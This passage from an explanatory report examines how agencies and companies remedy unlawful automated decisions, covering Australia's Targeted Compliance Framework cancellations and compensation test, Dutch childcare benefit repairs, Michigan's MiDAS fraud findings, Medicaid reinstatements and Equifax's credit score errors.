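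The ruling removed the claim that many people had owed nothing. If Chaplin had won, missing records would have undermined a large share of the old debts, but under the receipt method the sampled debts fall by only about 7% in total, according to Rudge and O'Donovan. They had warned that the government might have set its payments by comparing one unlawful method with another. The court instead upheld the method that the agency had used for most of the comparison.

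The ruling will apply to few new decisions, because Parliament has given apportionment priority over the receipt method for any calculation made since December 2025. An official who calculates a debt today from payslips like Chaplin's must therefore use apportionment, which the agency had abandoned as unlawful.

### The dispute over validation

Supporters of the law argued mainly that a full review would be disproportionate, because most individual errors were small, many had favoured the debtor, and the review would have cost far more than it returned. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee recommended that the Senate pass the bill. In *Additional Comments*, opposition members Antic, Blyth and Collins also supported clarifying the legal position, but complained that the government had left essential details of the payment scheme to later regulations.

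The government also argued that apportionment was a reasonable method, citing how it had gone largely unnoticed for decades. This is weak evidence, because people could hardly object to a calculation they did not know about, and an error of A$99 spread over several months is easy to miss.

Welfare groups proposed waiving the debts as a class. The Australian Greens' *Additional Comments* to the Senate report quote Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, as calling this the fairest solution. The Australian Council of Social Service proposed waiving only the debts on which work was paused. Robodebt shows that a class-wide remedy is workable, but the case for one was stronger there because averaging gave the agency no sound basis for any of those debts. Most people with an apportioned debt, by contrast, owed close to what they paid.

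After validation, nobody can succeed in a review on the ground of apportionment alone, though a reviewer who recalculates the debt for another reason may have to apportion again. The Greens also argued that validation would save little work because people could still ask for reviews that involve recalculation, but this overstates how much review remains. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected more accurately that the law denies people the chance to have their cases properly considered.

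Treating past decisions as final has also mostly favoured the government. The government considered it too distressing to reopen old debts for people who may have overpaid, but it can still raise new debts for the same years. Rudge and O'Donovan write that parliament removed a six-year limit on recovery in 2016 and has not restored it, although the royal commission recommended doing so. The High Court's judgment mentions a six-year limit for suing, but that period starts only when officials learn, or should have learned, of the facts. Employers need to keep pay records for only seven years, so a debtor may have to answer a claim after the evidence has gone.

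Criminal convictions are the most serious matter the law left unresolved. Between May 2018 and May 2023, prosecutors brought cases against 159 people whose debts involved apportionment, and two people were still in custody in November 2023. The 159 does not include earlier prosecutions. Rudge and O'Donovan argue that parliament's later approval of the calculation does not make a conviction based on a wrongly calculated debt sound. They also fear that accepting a payment of a few hundred dollars could prevent someone from appealing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman raised concern that the bill did not address these cases.

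Repeated validation may also weaken an agency's reasons to obey the law. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026) describes apportionment as one of a series of such cases. Parliament had already validated unlawful start dates for childcare subsidies in November 2025, and a bill introduced in February 2026 proposed to do the same for child-support decisions. In one of the child-support problems, the ombudsman found that Services Australia had knowingly failed to follow the law for six years. By November 2025 the agency had listed 144 possible breaches of the law in its work, 16 of which it thought needed new legislation. The government has not proposed a law to validate one well-known case, the unlawful cancellation of benefits under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

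## Benefits: review, reinstatement and compensation

When a benefits agency accepts that its decisions were unlawful, and parliament has not validated them, it has to work out what each person should get. It can restore everyone's payment, recalculate it, reread the files or ask people to claim. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States have tried all four, with very different results. Most of the faults were in fixed rules, and only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from past cases. Even in that case, officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm.

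### Four ways to decide again

Suppose a benefits agency has the same income fault and the same record as Ruth's bank, with 24,000 refusals, 2,400 of them wrong.

The agency can *reverse everyone* by paying all 24,000 people without requiring anyone to prove entitlement. Taxpayers then also fund the 21,600 people whom the agency was right to refuse. Australia came close to this when it refunded Robodebt debts.

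The agency can *re-run the cases with a corrected rule*. Its analysts do the work, and most people don't need to do anything before a payment arrives. The method works only where the data are accurate and the rule gives a definite answer.

The agency can *review each file*. Caseworkers can weigh facts that no rule covers, but two of them may judge the same file differently. At 500 files a week, the review would take 48 weeks.

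Finally, it can *invite claims*, as Australia does for income apportionment. This shifts much of the work to the people affected and reaches only those who reply.

The table compares the designs using these invented assumptions: 5% of wrongly refused people have files that lack the right data, reviewers miss 10% of wrong refusals and overturn 2% of correct ones, and 40% of people reply when the agency invites claims.

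| Design | Who bears most of the burden | Wrongly refused people who get nothing | People paid without being entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse everyone | Taxpayers | 0 | 21,600 |
| Re-run with a corrected rule | The agency's analysts | 120 | 0 |
| Review each file | Caseworkers, and everyone who waits for them | 240 | 432 |
| Invite claims | The people affected | 1,536 | 173 |

Whether to pay everyone or review each file depends heavily on how many of the decisions were wrong. Let *p* be the share of people who should be paid, *s* the sum each would get and *c* the cost of reviewing one file. Paying everyone wastes an average of (1 − *p*) × *s* per person, so it costs less than a perfect review whenever that amount is below *c*. Here *p* is only 0.1, so with payments of €1,000 the agency would waste €900 per person. If *p* were 0.9, it would waste €100, and a careful review could easily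 cost more than it saved. The formula also leaves out the harm that waiting does to the people affected, which is another reason against a slow review.

### A change from "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how hard the choice can be even for a small group. It requires people on unemployment benefits to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. Those who repeatedly fail lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payment cancelled. After a cancellation, they have to reapply and go unpaid for four weeks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and the benefits agency, Services Australia, decides on the penalties.

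Until April 2022, the law required an official to impose the penalty on someone who persistently failed to comply and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's wording from "must" to "may". From 8 April, an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's situation.

The software did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment at once, without anyone taking the new second step. A human was involved in every case, but at the wrong point to prevent the error.

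DEWR's policy staff intended the amendment to support existing practice. They assumed that the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the change while the bill was being drafted, and DEWR assured it that processes would stay the same. Quality checks missed the fault because they tested decisions against the same mistaken assumption.

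This led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy.

### A pause that few people knew about

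| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising DEWR on another matter, raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice on it |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, pauses these cancellations without announcing it |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary describes the pause to a Senate committee |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR first contacts the people affected |

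DEWR took almost ten months after the first warning to stop cancelling payments. At the average rate for the whole period, officials and software would have cancelled about 350 of the 985 payments in that time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when the legal risk was uncertain, but thought the department knew enough to stop by March 2024. In the ombudsman's view, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk while it waited for final advice.

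The pause was also incomplete. DEWR held back the cancellations manually while other parts of the framework kept running. Software wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a separate power, which the department paused on 24 September 2024. Five advocacy groups said in a statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), that staff and systems also kept suspending payments throughout. A suspended payment normally resumes with back pay once the person complies, but the money can arrive too late to pay the rent on time.

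The warning letters also continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found one from 7 February 2025, seven months into the pause, which told a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation. The threat could distress someone living on benefits even though nobody would carry it out. Stopping a decision system therefore also means finding the letters, guidance and web pages that describe it as still running. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for employment service providers, the contractors who work with job seekers, until June 2025.

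### The counterfactual test

DEWR did not consider an unlawful cancellation enough for compensation. It used a *counterfactual test* to determine whether the person would have had the same outcome if the decision had been made properly.

The test is easy to apply when the error lies in a calculation, as at Ruth's bank, because staff can put in the right figure. It is much harder when the law gives an official a choice, because there may be no single right answer. Reviewers then have to guess what an official would have chosen years earlier, either on the evidence available then or on better evidence found since.

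Reviewers followed DEWR's *Standard Operating Procedures Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration*. They took the administrative fault as given and asked whether an official using discretion properly would probably have continued the payment. They were to consider the person's circumstances together, including housing, illness, violence, literacy, caring duties and paid work, and could use information the original official never had. If so, DEWR paid four weeks' benefits at the person's previous rate. If an official would probably have cancelled the payment anyway, DEWR considered that the person had suffered no loss and paid nothing.

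Compensating only people who would probably have kept their payment without the fault can leave out many who lost money because of it, or include many who didn't. Suppose reviewers think that each of 100 people had a 40% chance of keeping their payment. If they are right, about 40 of the 100 lost money because of the fault, but the agency would compensate none of them. If the chance were 60%, it would compensate all 100, including about 40 who would have lost the payment lawfully. The agency could instead pay each person in proportion to their chance, which would bring the total closer to the real loss. However, each person would get too much or too little, and old files can't support such precise estimates.

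The argument for the test is that compensation should put people where they would have been without the fault. Paying more uses public money to leave some people better off than if the agency had obeyed the law. It would also be hard to explain to someone in similar circumstances whose payment was lawfully cancelled by officials in March 2022, a month before the rule changed.

The argument against this test is that the agency created the uncertainty by never making the decision. If an official had considered the job seeker's circumstances in 2022, there would be a record of the reasons, and the job seeker could have challenged them. Under the test, a lack of evidence in the file counts against the job seeker, even though the agency's own omission contributed to it. An agency could keep the test but reverse the burden of proof, paying everyone unless it can show that a lawful decision would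 have had the same outcome.

DEWR used this compensation scheme because social security law limits back payments, so it could not simply restore the old benefits. The scheme requires an individual assessment of each person's loss, which gave the department a legal reason to review files one by one. However, the government could have asked parliament for a simpler scheme, as it did for income apportionment.

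### What the review of 964 people found

Reviewers first examined the records that DEWR, Services Australia and employment service providers already held. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* describes this stage as repaying people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information on file, a more generous description than the one in the written procedure. If the records were insufficient or seemed to justify cancellation, the department asked the person for more information.

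| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Had a payment unlawfully cancelled | 964 |
| Recommended for compensation from the files alone | 603 |
| Asked for more information | 361 |
| Replied | 54 |
| Recommended after replying | 37 |
| Recommended after a second look at the files | 11 |
| Not recommended by 1 December 2025 | 313 |

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. One of the 603 proved ineligible because they had received another benefit for the same weeks.

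The first stage worked fairly well. Within four months of first contacting people, DEWR had paid more than 600 of them without requiring any evidence from them.

In the second stage, only 15% of the people DEWR asked for information replied, but 69% of those who replied were successful. If the roughly 300 who did not reply had equally good cases, about 200 of them missed out. That estimate is probably too high, since people with strong cases have more reason to reply. But the group had high rates of homelessness and illness, and the department was asking about events up to three years old, so not replying is weak evidence of a weak case.

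Compensating the other 313 people at the average payment would have cost about A$450,000, so the test saved about A$467 in compensation for each of the 964 people. If reviewing a file, having a colleague check it and writing to the person cost more than that on average, DEWR would have spent less by paying everybody. DEWR has not published the cost of the review, but each case went through several stages and required an experienced official to read years of records.

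### Why the ombudsman found the review unfair

The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the approach was not fair or reasonable, mainly because of the burden of proof. People who disagreed with the result had to find old evidence themselves, even though the agencies had made the error and taken years to correct it. Had DEWR acted when it first received advice, people might have remembered more and kept more documents. The ombudsman also reasoned that even if an official might lawfully have penalised a person, that person had still lost the money for food and rent through an unlawful act.

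The letters made it harder for people to respond. DEWR's first letter did not include when or why the department had cancelled their payment. The letter announcing compensation omitted the amount, so recipients could not judge whether the amount was right or whether to ask for more.

A third objection concerned losses beyond the four weeks' benefits, such as late fees or interest on a loan. People had to claim these separately, after the first process, and no one had done so by December 2025. Some of the 964 people who lost a month's income very likely paid late fees, but they probably did not claim them because doing so required a second form, and most of the group had ignored the first letter. The ombudsman thought DEWR should have asked about all losses at the start, including stress and trauma, and helped people to describe them.

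In its reply, DEWR pointed to the 603 people it had recommended for compensation without asking them for anything. It had also told everyone it could reach that they could claim for further losses. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it, including those to explain decisions clearly and to invite people to describe their losses before it decides on compensation.

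The ombudsman did not say that DEWR should have paid everyone automatically, although an earlier recommendation was that both agencies plan for large-scale remedies as well as individual ones. Paying all 964 people seems the better choice, because at least two-thirds qualified even under the department's own test, the sums were small, and excluding the rest would probably have saved even less.

### Two missing days

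A separate fault affected far more people, but the argument for paying all of them is weaker. When someone's payment was suspended, they had four weeks to get back in touch or meet a requirement before losing it altogether. In December 2020 the software began counting the four weeks from when it notified people of their failure, instead of from when it sent instructions for reconnecting. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, this effectively cut the time by two days.

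Economic Justice Australia estimates that roughly 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. DEWR discovered the fault in September 2024 while changing the system and paused these cancellations that month.

If the fault was in a date, re-running the cases can add the missing days and list everyone whose payment the software cancelled too early. The counterfactual test also requires knowing who would have used those days to reconnect. The records do not show this, because once a payment had gone, nobody had the same reason to reconnect on day 27.

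The department has argued that many people lost nothing. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* notes that people received up to four messages before the cancellation, and that a large majority of those who failed to reconnect reported having a job three months later. Many had therefore probably stopped needing the benefit, but not necessarily by the day it ended. Someone who found work in the eleventh week may have gone ten weeks without income.

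The government therefore combined a data search with an invitation to claim. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced that the department would focus on people most likely to have suffered a loss, considering whether they had found a job, earned too much to qualify or received another benefit. In October 2026 the department began emailing invitations in batches. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026), a brief news item, reports that more than 50,000 people were invited, about a sixth of the estimated total. The invitations also cover people who lost payments for refusing or leaving a job, so the share of the larger group that was invited may be lower.

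The scheme corrects several faults of the first review. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, staff should send an invitation when in doubt, explain which cancellation it concerns and let people claim all their losses at once. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out how much proof each kind of claim needs:

| Claim | Usual evidence |
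|---|---|
| The benefits the person would have received | A written statement |
| Other financial losses up to A$250 | A written statement, for instance about a late fee |
| Larger or non-financial losses | Documents such as bank statements or medical reports |

Anyone can apply without an invitation, and DEWR aims to decide within 90 days. The department counts non-financial loss only if the person suffered an injury, an illness or damage to their reputation. Stress or humiliation alone does not qualify, although the ombudsman had wanted the department to consider it.

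The main weakness is still the low reply rate. If 15% of the 50,000 people respond, the same share as in the first review, 42,500 will get nothing. The new invitations should get more replies because they offer money for a stated error, whereas the earlier letters often went to people whose cancellation DEWR had provisionally found appropriate. However, emails sent to addresses from 2021 may not reach the people concerned.

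The advocacy groups want full back pay and compensation for everyone affected. Many of those people left benefits for a job, so a much larger share of those paid would have lost nothing than in the group of 964. A reasonable compromise would be to automatically pay anyone who successfully reapplied for benefits within a few weeks of the cancellation, because the agency already knows that they still needed the money and how long they went without it.

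### Restarting before the repair was finished

On 26 October 2026, in the same month the invitations began, the government restored two of the paused powers. Officials can again cancel the payments of people who fail to reconnect within four weeks and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* says that the software now uses the correct dates and that notices explain what people must do, the deadline and how to seek a review.

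The power used to make the 985 unlawful cancellations remains paused. DEWR's current secretary, Duggan, says in the statement *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that it will return only with safeguards that ensure human involvement and proper discretion. The department expects it to return in early 2027.

The Antipoverty Centre and its co-signatories object that legal questions about the framework remain unanswered and that callers to the department's helpline routinely wait more than three hours. The digital safeguards that parliament required in 2022 are still in draft. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the centre responded with a guide to recipients' rights.

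Correcting the date calculation removes the known reason for keeping reconnection cancellations paused, so DEWR can defend restarting them. But a pause puts pressure on an agency to finish the repair, and that pressure drops once the system restarts. The same staff may also have to handle new disputes alongside old claims. DEWR could have made sending all the invitations a condition of restarting.

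### Dutch childcare benefits: a quick check that missed thousands

For years the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay entire childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or unproven suspicions of fraud. A self-learning risk model helped select applications for checks. Officials then decided the cases under a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Parents lost homes, jobs and relationships while paying debts they should never have had.

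Parents apply for compensation, and officials first make a quick check for signs that the authority treated them wrongly. Those who pass receive €30,000, however small their original loss. This flat sum was meant to bring relief before a slower, fuller assessment was complete. In that assessment, officials reconstruct what happened year by year. Parents with larger losses can seek more.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Of these, 14,805 (34%) had failed the quick check, and officials recognised them only later. They would have received nothing if the quick check had been final.

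A quick check is therefore much safer for accepting people than for rejecting them. A file may contain clear signs of bad treatment, but if it doesn't, that may only be because nobody wrote them down. DEWR's review also searched the files and then gave people a second chance, yet only 7% of the people it recommended came through the second stage. The two groups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the Dutch figure gives a reason to doubt that all 313 unsuccessful people in Australia had lost nothing.

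The recovery has been thorough but expensive, with a total cost of €6.9 billion. Parents received €1.7 billion of this through the main compensation routes, and the €30,000 payments alone would account for about €1.3 billion. The rest covers cancelling victims' public debts, paying off many of their private ones, and separate payments to their children and former partners. It also covers money for municipalities to help families with housing, work and health, as well as the staff who assess cases, legal help and penalties for late decisions.

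The spending shows how far the harm had spread beyond the original decision. Repaying a wrongly recovered benefit would have been fairly cheap early on, but after several years the government was also paying creditors, landlords and the victims' children. The spending does not mean that officials consumed three euros for every one they paid out.

Delays then harmed parents a second time. The recovery organisation repeatedly missed legal deadlines for the full assessment, and parents went to court to force a decision. Judges set new deadlines with daily penalties for delay, and the organisation missed many of those too. The penalties give some money to parents who sue, but they don't add assessors. They also push the organisation to handle cases in the order of court deadlines, so a parent with a lawyer can be assessed before one in greater need who has waited without suing.

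### Michigan: when most findings were wrong

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used fixed rules to look for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated a missing or unsatisfactory answer as grounds for finding fraud. In some cases it spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt later did over a year. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

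The agency ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed old cases. It looked first at 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% did not involve fraud. The wider review gave these results:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings (70%) were wrong. The 44% error rate among findings involving staff shows that human involvement does not guarantee a sound decision. We cannot tell from the comparison how much staff reduced errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

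Because 85% of the computer-only findings were wrong, the state had little reason to keep any of them in force during the review. It could have cancelled them all, returned the money and reopened the minority that still looked suspicious. That would have temporarily cleared about 6,000 people whose fraud findings may have been correct. Leaving the findings in place kept about 34,000 people wrongly marked as frauds, while their debts could grow and the state could seize their wages. A fraud finding, unlike an ordinary refusal, is an accusation, so the state should have to prove it.

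Michigan refunded about US$21 million it had taken, but the refunds did not cover the bankruptcies, evictions and lost jobs that followed. Victims sued in 2015, and the state's supreme court did not rule until 2022 that they could claim damages. A court approved a US$20 million settlement in 2024. The refunds came within a few years because the state's own accounts showed what it had collected. No record showed what losing that money had done to each person, and the state disputed that it owed anything for that harm, so compensation took almost nine years.

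### Medicaid: restoring coverage in bulk

The fastest large reversal was in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States had suspended most removals during the pandemic and began checking eligibility again in spring 2023. Federal rules required them to renew people automatically where existing data showed they were eligible.

In many states the software checked households when it should have checked each person. For example, a mother and son might have an income too high for her to qualify but well below the higher limit for children. The state had enough data to renew the son, but because the software could not renew the whole household, it sent a form. If nobody returned the form, the state removed them both. Children were especially likely to lose coverage this way, although nothing in the data suggested that they had become ineligible.

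On 30 August 2023 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told all states to check for the fault. Three weeks later it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had found it, and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Affected states had to stop removing people in this way until they had fixed their software, and to restore coverage from the date it had ended. This took some states weeks and others months.

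The states reinstated people as a group, without requiring each family to show that it would have kept its coverage under a proper process. They then rechecked their eligibility with corrected software. Some of those reinstated probably no longer qualified, but this error was easy to correct because the states could lawfully end their coverage after the new check.

### Why some reversals were fast

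States restored coverage to nearly half a million people in less time than DEWR took to make its first contact with 964, so the size of the group does not explain the difference. It helped that the main effect of the error was still a setting in the states' own records. Changing it restored the benefit itself from the date of the loss, and doctors could then bill Medicaid for care already given. DEWR had to pay cash for four-week periods that had ended long before, under a scheme that required a finding about each person.

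The age of the decisions also mattered. The first Medicaid removals were only months old, so most addresses were still current and families had not built up years of debt. In the Dutch case, every year of delay added losses that somebody had to trace and value.

The states could also tell from the fault whom to restore. They could list the people they had removed for an unreturned form after a household check, without guessing what anyone would have done. Michigan had an equally clear list of fraud findings made by computer alone, so a clear list is not enough by itself. The Medicaid states also had a federal regulator that could withhold funding, and the federal government shared the cost of the restored coverage. By contrast, Michigan's agency was using its own money to correct its error, and DEWR chose the test for its own mistakes.

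An agency can copy part of this even where the full remedy will take years. It can first reverse what it still controls, by resuming payments, pausing collection or deleting a fraud mark, and decide on compensation later. DEWR could have repaid four weeks' benefits in the summer of 2024 and asked about late fees afterwards. Even a quick remedy could not undo all the harm in the Medicaid cases. A family that paid a doctor while uninsured could seek reimbursement, but a child who had gone without asthma medicine for two months could not be given the missed treatment afterwards.

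## Lending: corrected scores, credit files and refused loans

States could restore Medicaid coverage by changing their own records. A loan refusal is harder to undo because several companies are usually involved. A credit reporting agency such as Equifax collects people's borrowing histories and sells reports and scores based on them. A lender uses the score to approve, price or refuse a loan, and other lenders can later see that the person applied. The agency can correct its score in a day, but it cannot reverse the decisions lenders have already made using the old one.

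### What a corrected score reverses

Suppose Ruth wants a mortgage for a €200,000 flat. A credit agency sends her bank a score 30 points too low, and the bank refuses her. A second lender accepts her at a higher interest rate, but by then the seller has found another buyer, so she uses the loan for a different flat. The agency then discovers its mistake and corrects her score.

| Step | Does the corrected score reverse it? | What else it would take |
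|---|---|---|
| The agency calculates a wrong score | Yes, for every score it sells from then on | The bank still has the old score in its file |
| The bank refuses her | No | The bank has to decide again |
| Her application leaves an *inquiry* on her credit file | No, because she did apply | Time: US agencies usually remove inquiries after two years |
| The second lender charges her more | No | A lower rate, and a refund of the extra interest |
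| The seller finds another buyer | No | Nothing returns the flat, so only money is left |

The credit inquiry left by a refused application is easy to overlook. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024) explains that only a "hard" inquiry, the kind that follows an application for credit, appears on a credit report and affects the score. It usually lowers the score by a few points, which is harmless for most people. But if a lender wrongly refuses a borrower whose score is just above the next lender's threshold, the lost points could lead to a second refusal.

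### Where the duties of US lenders end

US law gives borrowers more help with their credit file than with the decision based on it. A lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give its main reasons or explain how to get them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency, disclose the score it used and explain how to get a free copy of the report. People who receive materially worse terms because of their report should get a notice too, but a lender can instead send every applicant their score, which does little to alert those who paid too much.

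The borrower can then dispute an entry in her file. The agency has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends more information, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If it deletes an item, it must, if she asks, notify any lender she names that received her report in the past six months and any employer she names that received it in the past two years. The agency does not have to notify anyone else, and a lender that receives the notice does not have to act on it.

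No general US rule makes a lender reconsider an old application after someone corrects a score or a report. There are a few exceptions:

- Since 2014, homeowners have been able to appeal when a large mortgage company refuses to modify their loan. They must have applied at least 90 days before a foreclosure sale, and they have 14 days to appeal.
- Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, normally expects lenders to correct material errors in credit data and resubmit the loan for assessment, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Notice*. This protects Fannie Mae as the buyer and concerns loans that lenders want to sell to it.
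- A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results confidential only if it corrects what it finds. The official commentary on the rule mentions offering credit to people the lender wrongly refused.
- A court or regulator can order new offers in a particular case.

Outside these exceptions, the borrower's practical remedy is to apply again. She may succeed, but the loan will be on current terms and her file will show another inquiry.

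### Corrections that do not last

Even the credit file can be hard to correct. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month. It also found that in the vast majority, the company adopted the answer of the lender or debt collector that had supplied the disputed information, without reviewing that answer. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

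Deleted entries also came back. Equifax normally hid a deleted entry but kept a trace of it, so its software could block the same information if a lender reported it again. Sometimes it erased the entry completely, leaving the software nothing to match. The block could also fail when a creditor sold a debt to a new collector, whose report looked different. A lasting correction therefore requires the agency to keep a record of what it deleted and why.

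Another fault shows that correcting records can take much longer than repairing the software that damaged them. In March 2022 a coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files, so that one unpaid bill could look like two. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April, but according to the CFPB it did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup it found another 10,000 duplicates, some dating from 2020. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a $2.2 million settlement covering about 37,000 people, who could claim up to $600 each if they applied by September 2026.

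### Equifax's three weeks of wrong scores

A larger Equifax fault began in the same month, on 17 March 2022, when the company changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The software began using a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate inputs such as the age of a person's oldest account. The fault was an ordinary programming error that affected the data fed into the statistical scoring models.

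Equifax began investigating on 22 March and fully corrected the error on 8 April. Lenders first heard about it around the third week of May, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*. The article's industry source said Equifax had assured lenders that the underlying credit data was sound. If so, a borrower who checked her credit report would have found nothing to dispute, because the error was in the score calculation rather than her file.

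| Measure | Size |
|---|---|
| Scores based on Equifax data that may have been wrong, according to Fannie Mae | About 12% |
| People whose reported score or underlying figures differed from the correct ones | About 4 million |
| People whose score was at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 |
| People whose score was at least 25 points too low | 139,000 |

Nobody has published a count of the people who were refused a loan or charged more as a result. Equifax said publicly that only a small number may have received a different decision, while the CFPB thought that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Both could be right, since a 25-point drop affects a borrower only if it takes them below a lender's threshold. A letter from US lawmakers, published by Senator Warren's office, describes a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores but the average change was only eight points.

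The count is also missing because no single company had all the information needed to produce it. Equifax knew which scores had changed, while the lenders knew their own decisions and thresholds. Finding the people who had lost a loan required both sets of records, and no rule made the companies combine them. Equifax advised anyone who suspected a problem to contact the lender.

### Relief for people who already had a loan

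The mortgage industry responded, mainly on behalf of borrowers whose loans had gone through. In June 2022, Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) instructed lenders to obtain corrected scores and use them to recalculate the fees that Fannie Mae charges for riskier loans. Lenders did not have to reassess the applications, and a loan remained acceptable even if the corrected score was below the minimum.

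That last rule protected people who had relied on an approval to buy a home. But the letter contained no instructions about people lenders had refused because their score was too low.

Even the price corrections reached borrowers indirectly. Fannie Mae charges its fees to the lender, which usually passes them on through the interest rate, so a fee reduction helps the borrower only if the lender passes that on too. In a letter to lenders, the head of Equifax's mortgage business offered to reimburse them for higher fees and asked how they planned to compensate customers (Crabtree 2022). In a settlement with Pennsylvania, where about 51,000 people had scores that were too low, Equifax agreed to keep reimbursing lenders that requested it by the end of 2024. It also paid $485,000, all of which went to the state.

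New York reached a similar settlement for $725,000. The wrong scores had led lenders and insurers to charge some customers there more, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. A company that overcharged someone for a loan or insurance policy can work out the correct price and refund the difference, but it can't do this for an applicant it refused, because there is no price to correct.

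### The $100 million settlement

Consumers sued Equifax in 2022. In September 2023, a federal judge dismissed their negligence claim but let them proceed under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit files, according to Law360. In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay the government a $15 million penalty and to review and monitor code changes that could affect consumers. It did not order refunds for people with wrong scores.

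In August 2026 the two sides agreed on a $100 million fund. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that the consumers' lawyers call it the largest class settlement ever under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Equifax denies liability. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, a page from Gibbs Mura, one of the law firms involved.

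Each person who submits a valid claim will receive an equal share, which the lawyers estimate at $95 to $280 in the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). About $65 million would remain after legal fees of up to a third and other costs, so the estimate implies that only 6% to 17% of the four million people will claim. If all of them did, each would receive about $16.

Paying claimants equal shares avoids four million separate investigations but ignores the size of each loss. A person whose score was off by two points can receive as much as someone who lost a mortgage, provided both sign a statement that they believe they were harmed. Someone with a large loss could recover more by opting out and suing alone, but had only 60 days from the notice to do so. People who do nothing receive no money and still lose their right to sue over the error. On 30 November 2026, people who had not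 yet claimed had four weeks left to do so, according to Hurley (2026), in *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*.

The settlement's mailing list comes from a 2022 analysis in which Equifax simulated the correct scores and compared them with the ones it had sold. Equifax had done the hardest part of the tracing within months. The notices went out about four years later, when many recipients would have forgotten which lender refused them or discarded the letter. A notice in the summer of 2022 could have told people their corrected score while they still had time to go back to the lender.

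### Wells Fargo and the homes it sold

Wells Fargo's error affected far fewer people, but many of them lost their homes. When homeowners fall behind on a mortgage, the lender can offer a *loan modification*, such as a lower rate or a longer term, so that they can afford to stay. The bank used software to check who qualified under government-backed programmes. The software overstated the lawyers' fees for a foreclosure, which made some homeowners appear not to qualify. The bank never charged them those fees, so they could not have spotted the mistake on a bill. The software did fixed arithmetic and used no machine learning, though a court later called the mistake an "algorithmic error".

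The number of known victims grew with each review. In August 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed more than 600 wrongful refusals and about 400 foreclosures, and had set aside $8 million, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. At the time, the bank believed the error had ended in October 2015. Three months later it extended the period to April 2018 and raised the figures to about 870 refusals and 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). Lawyers found more affected homeowners after the first court settlement.

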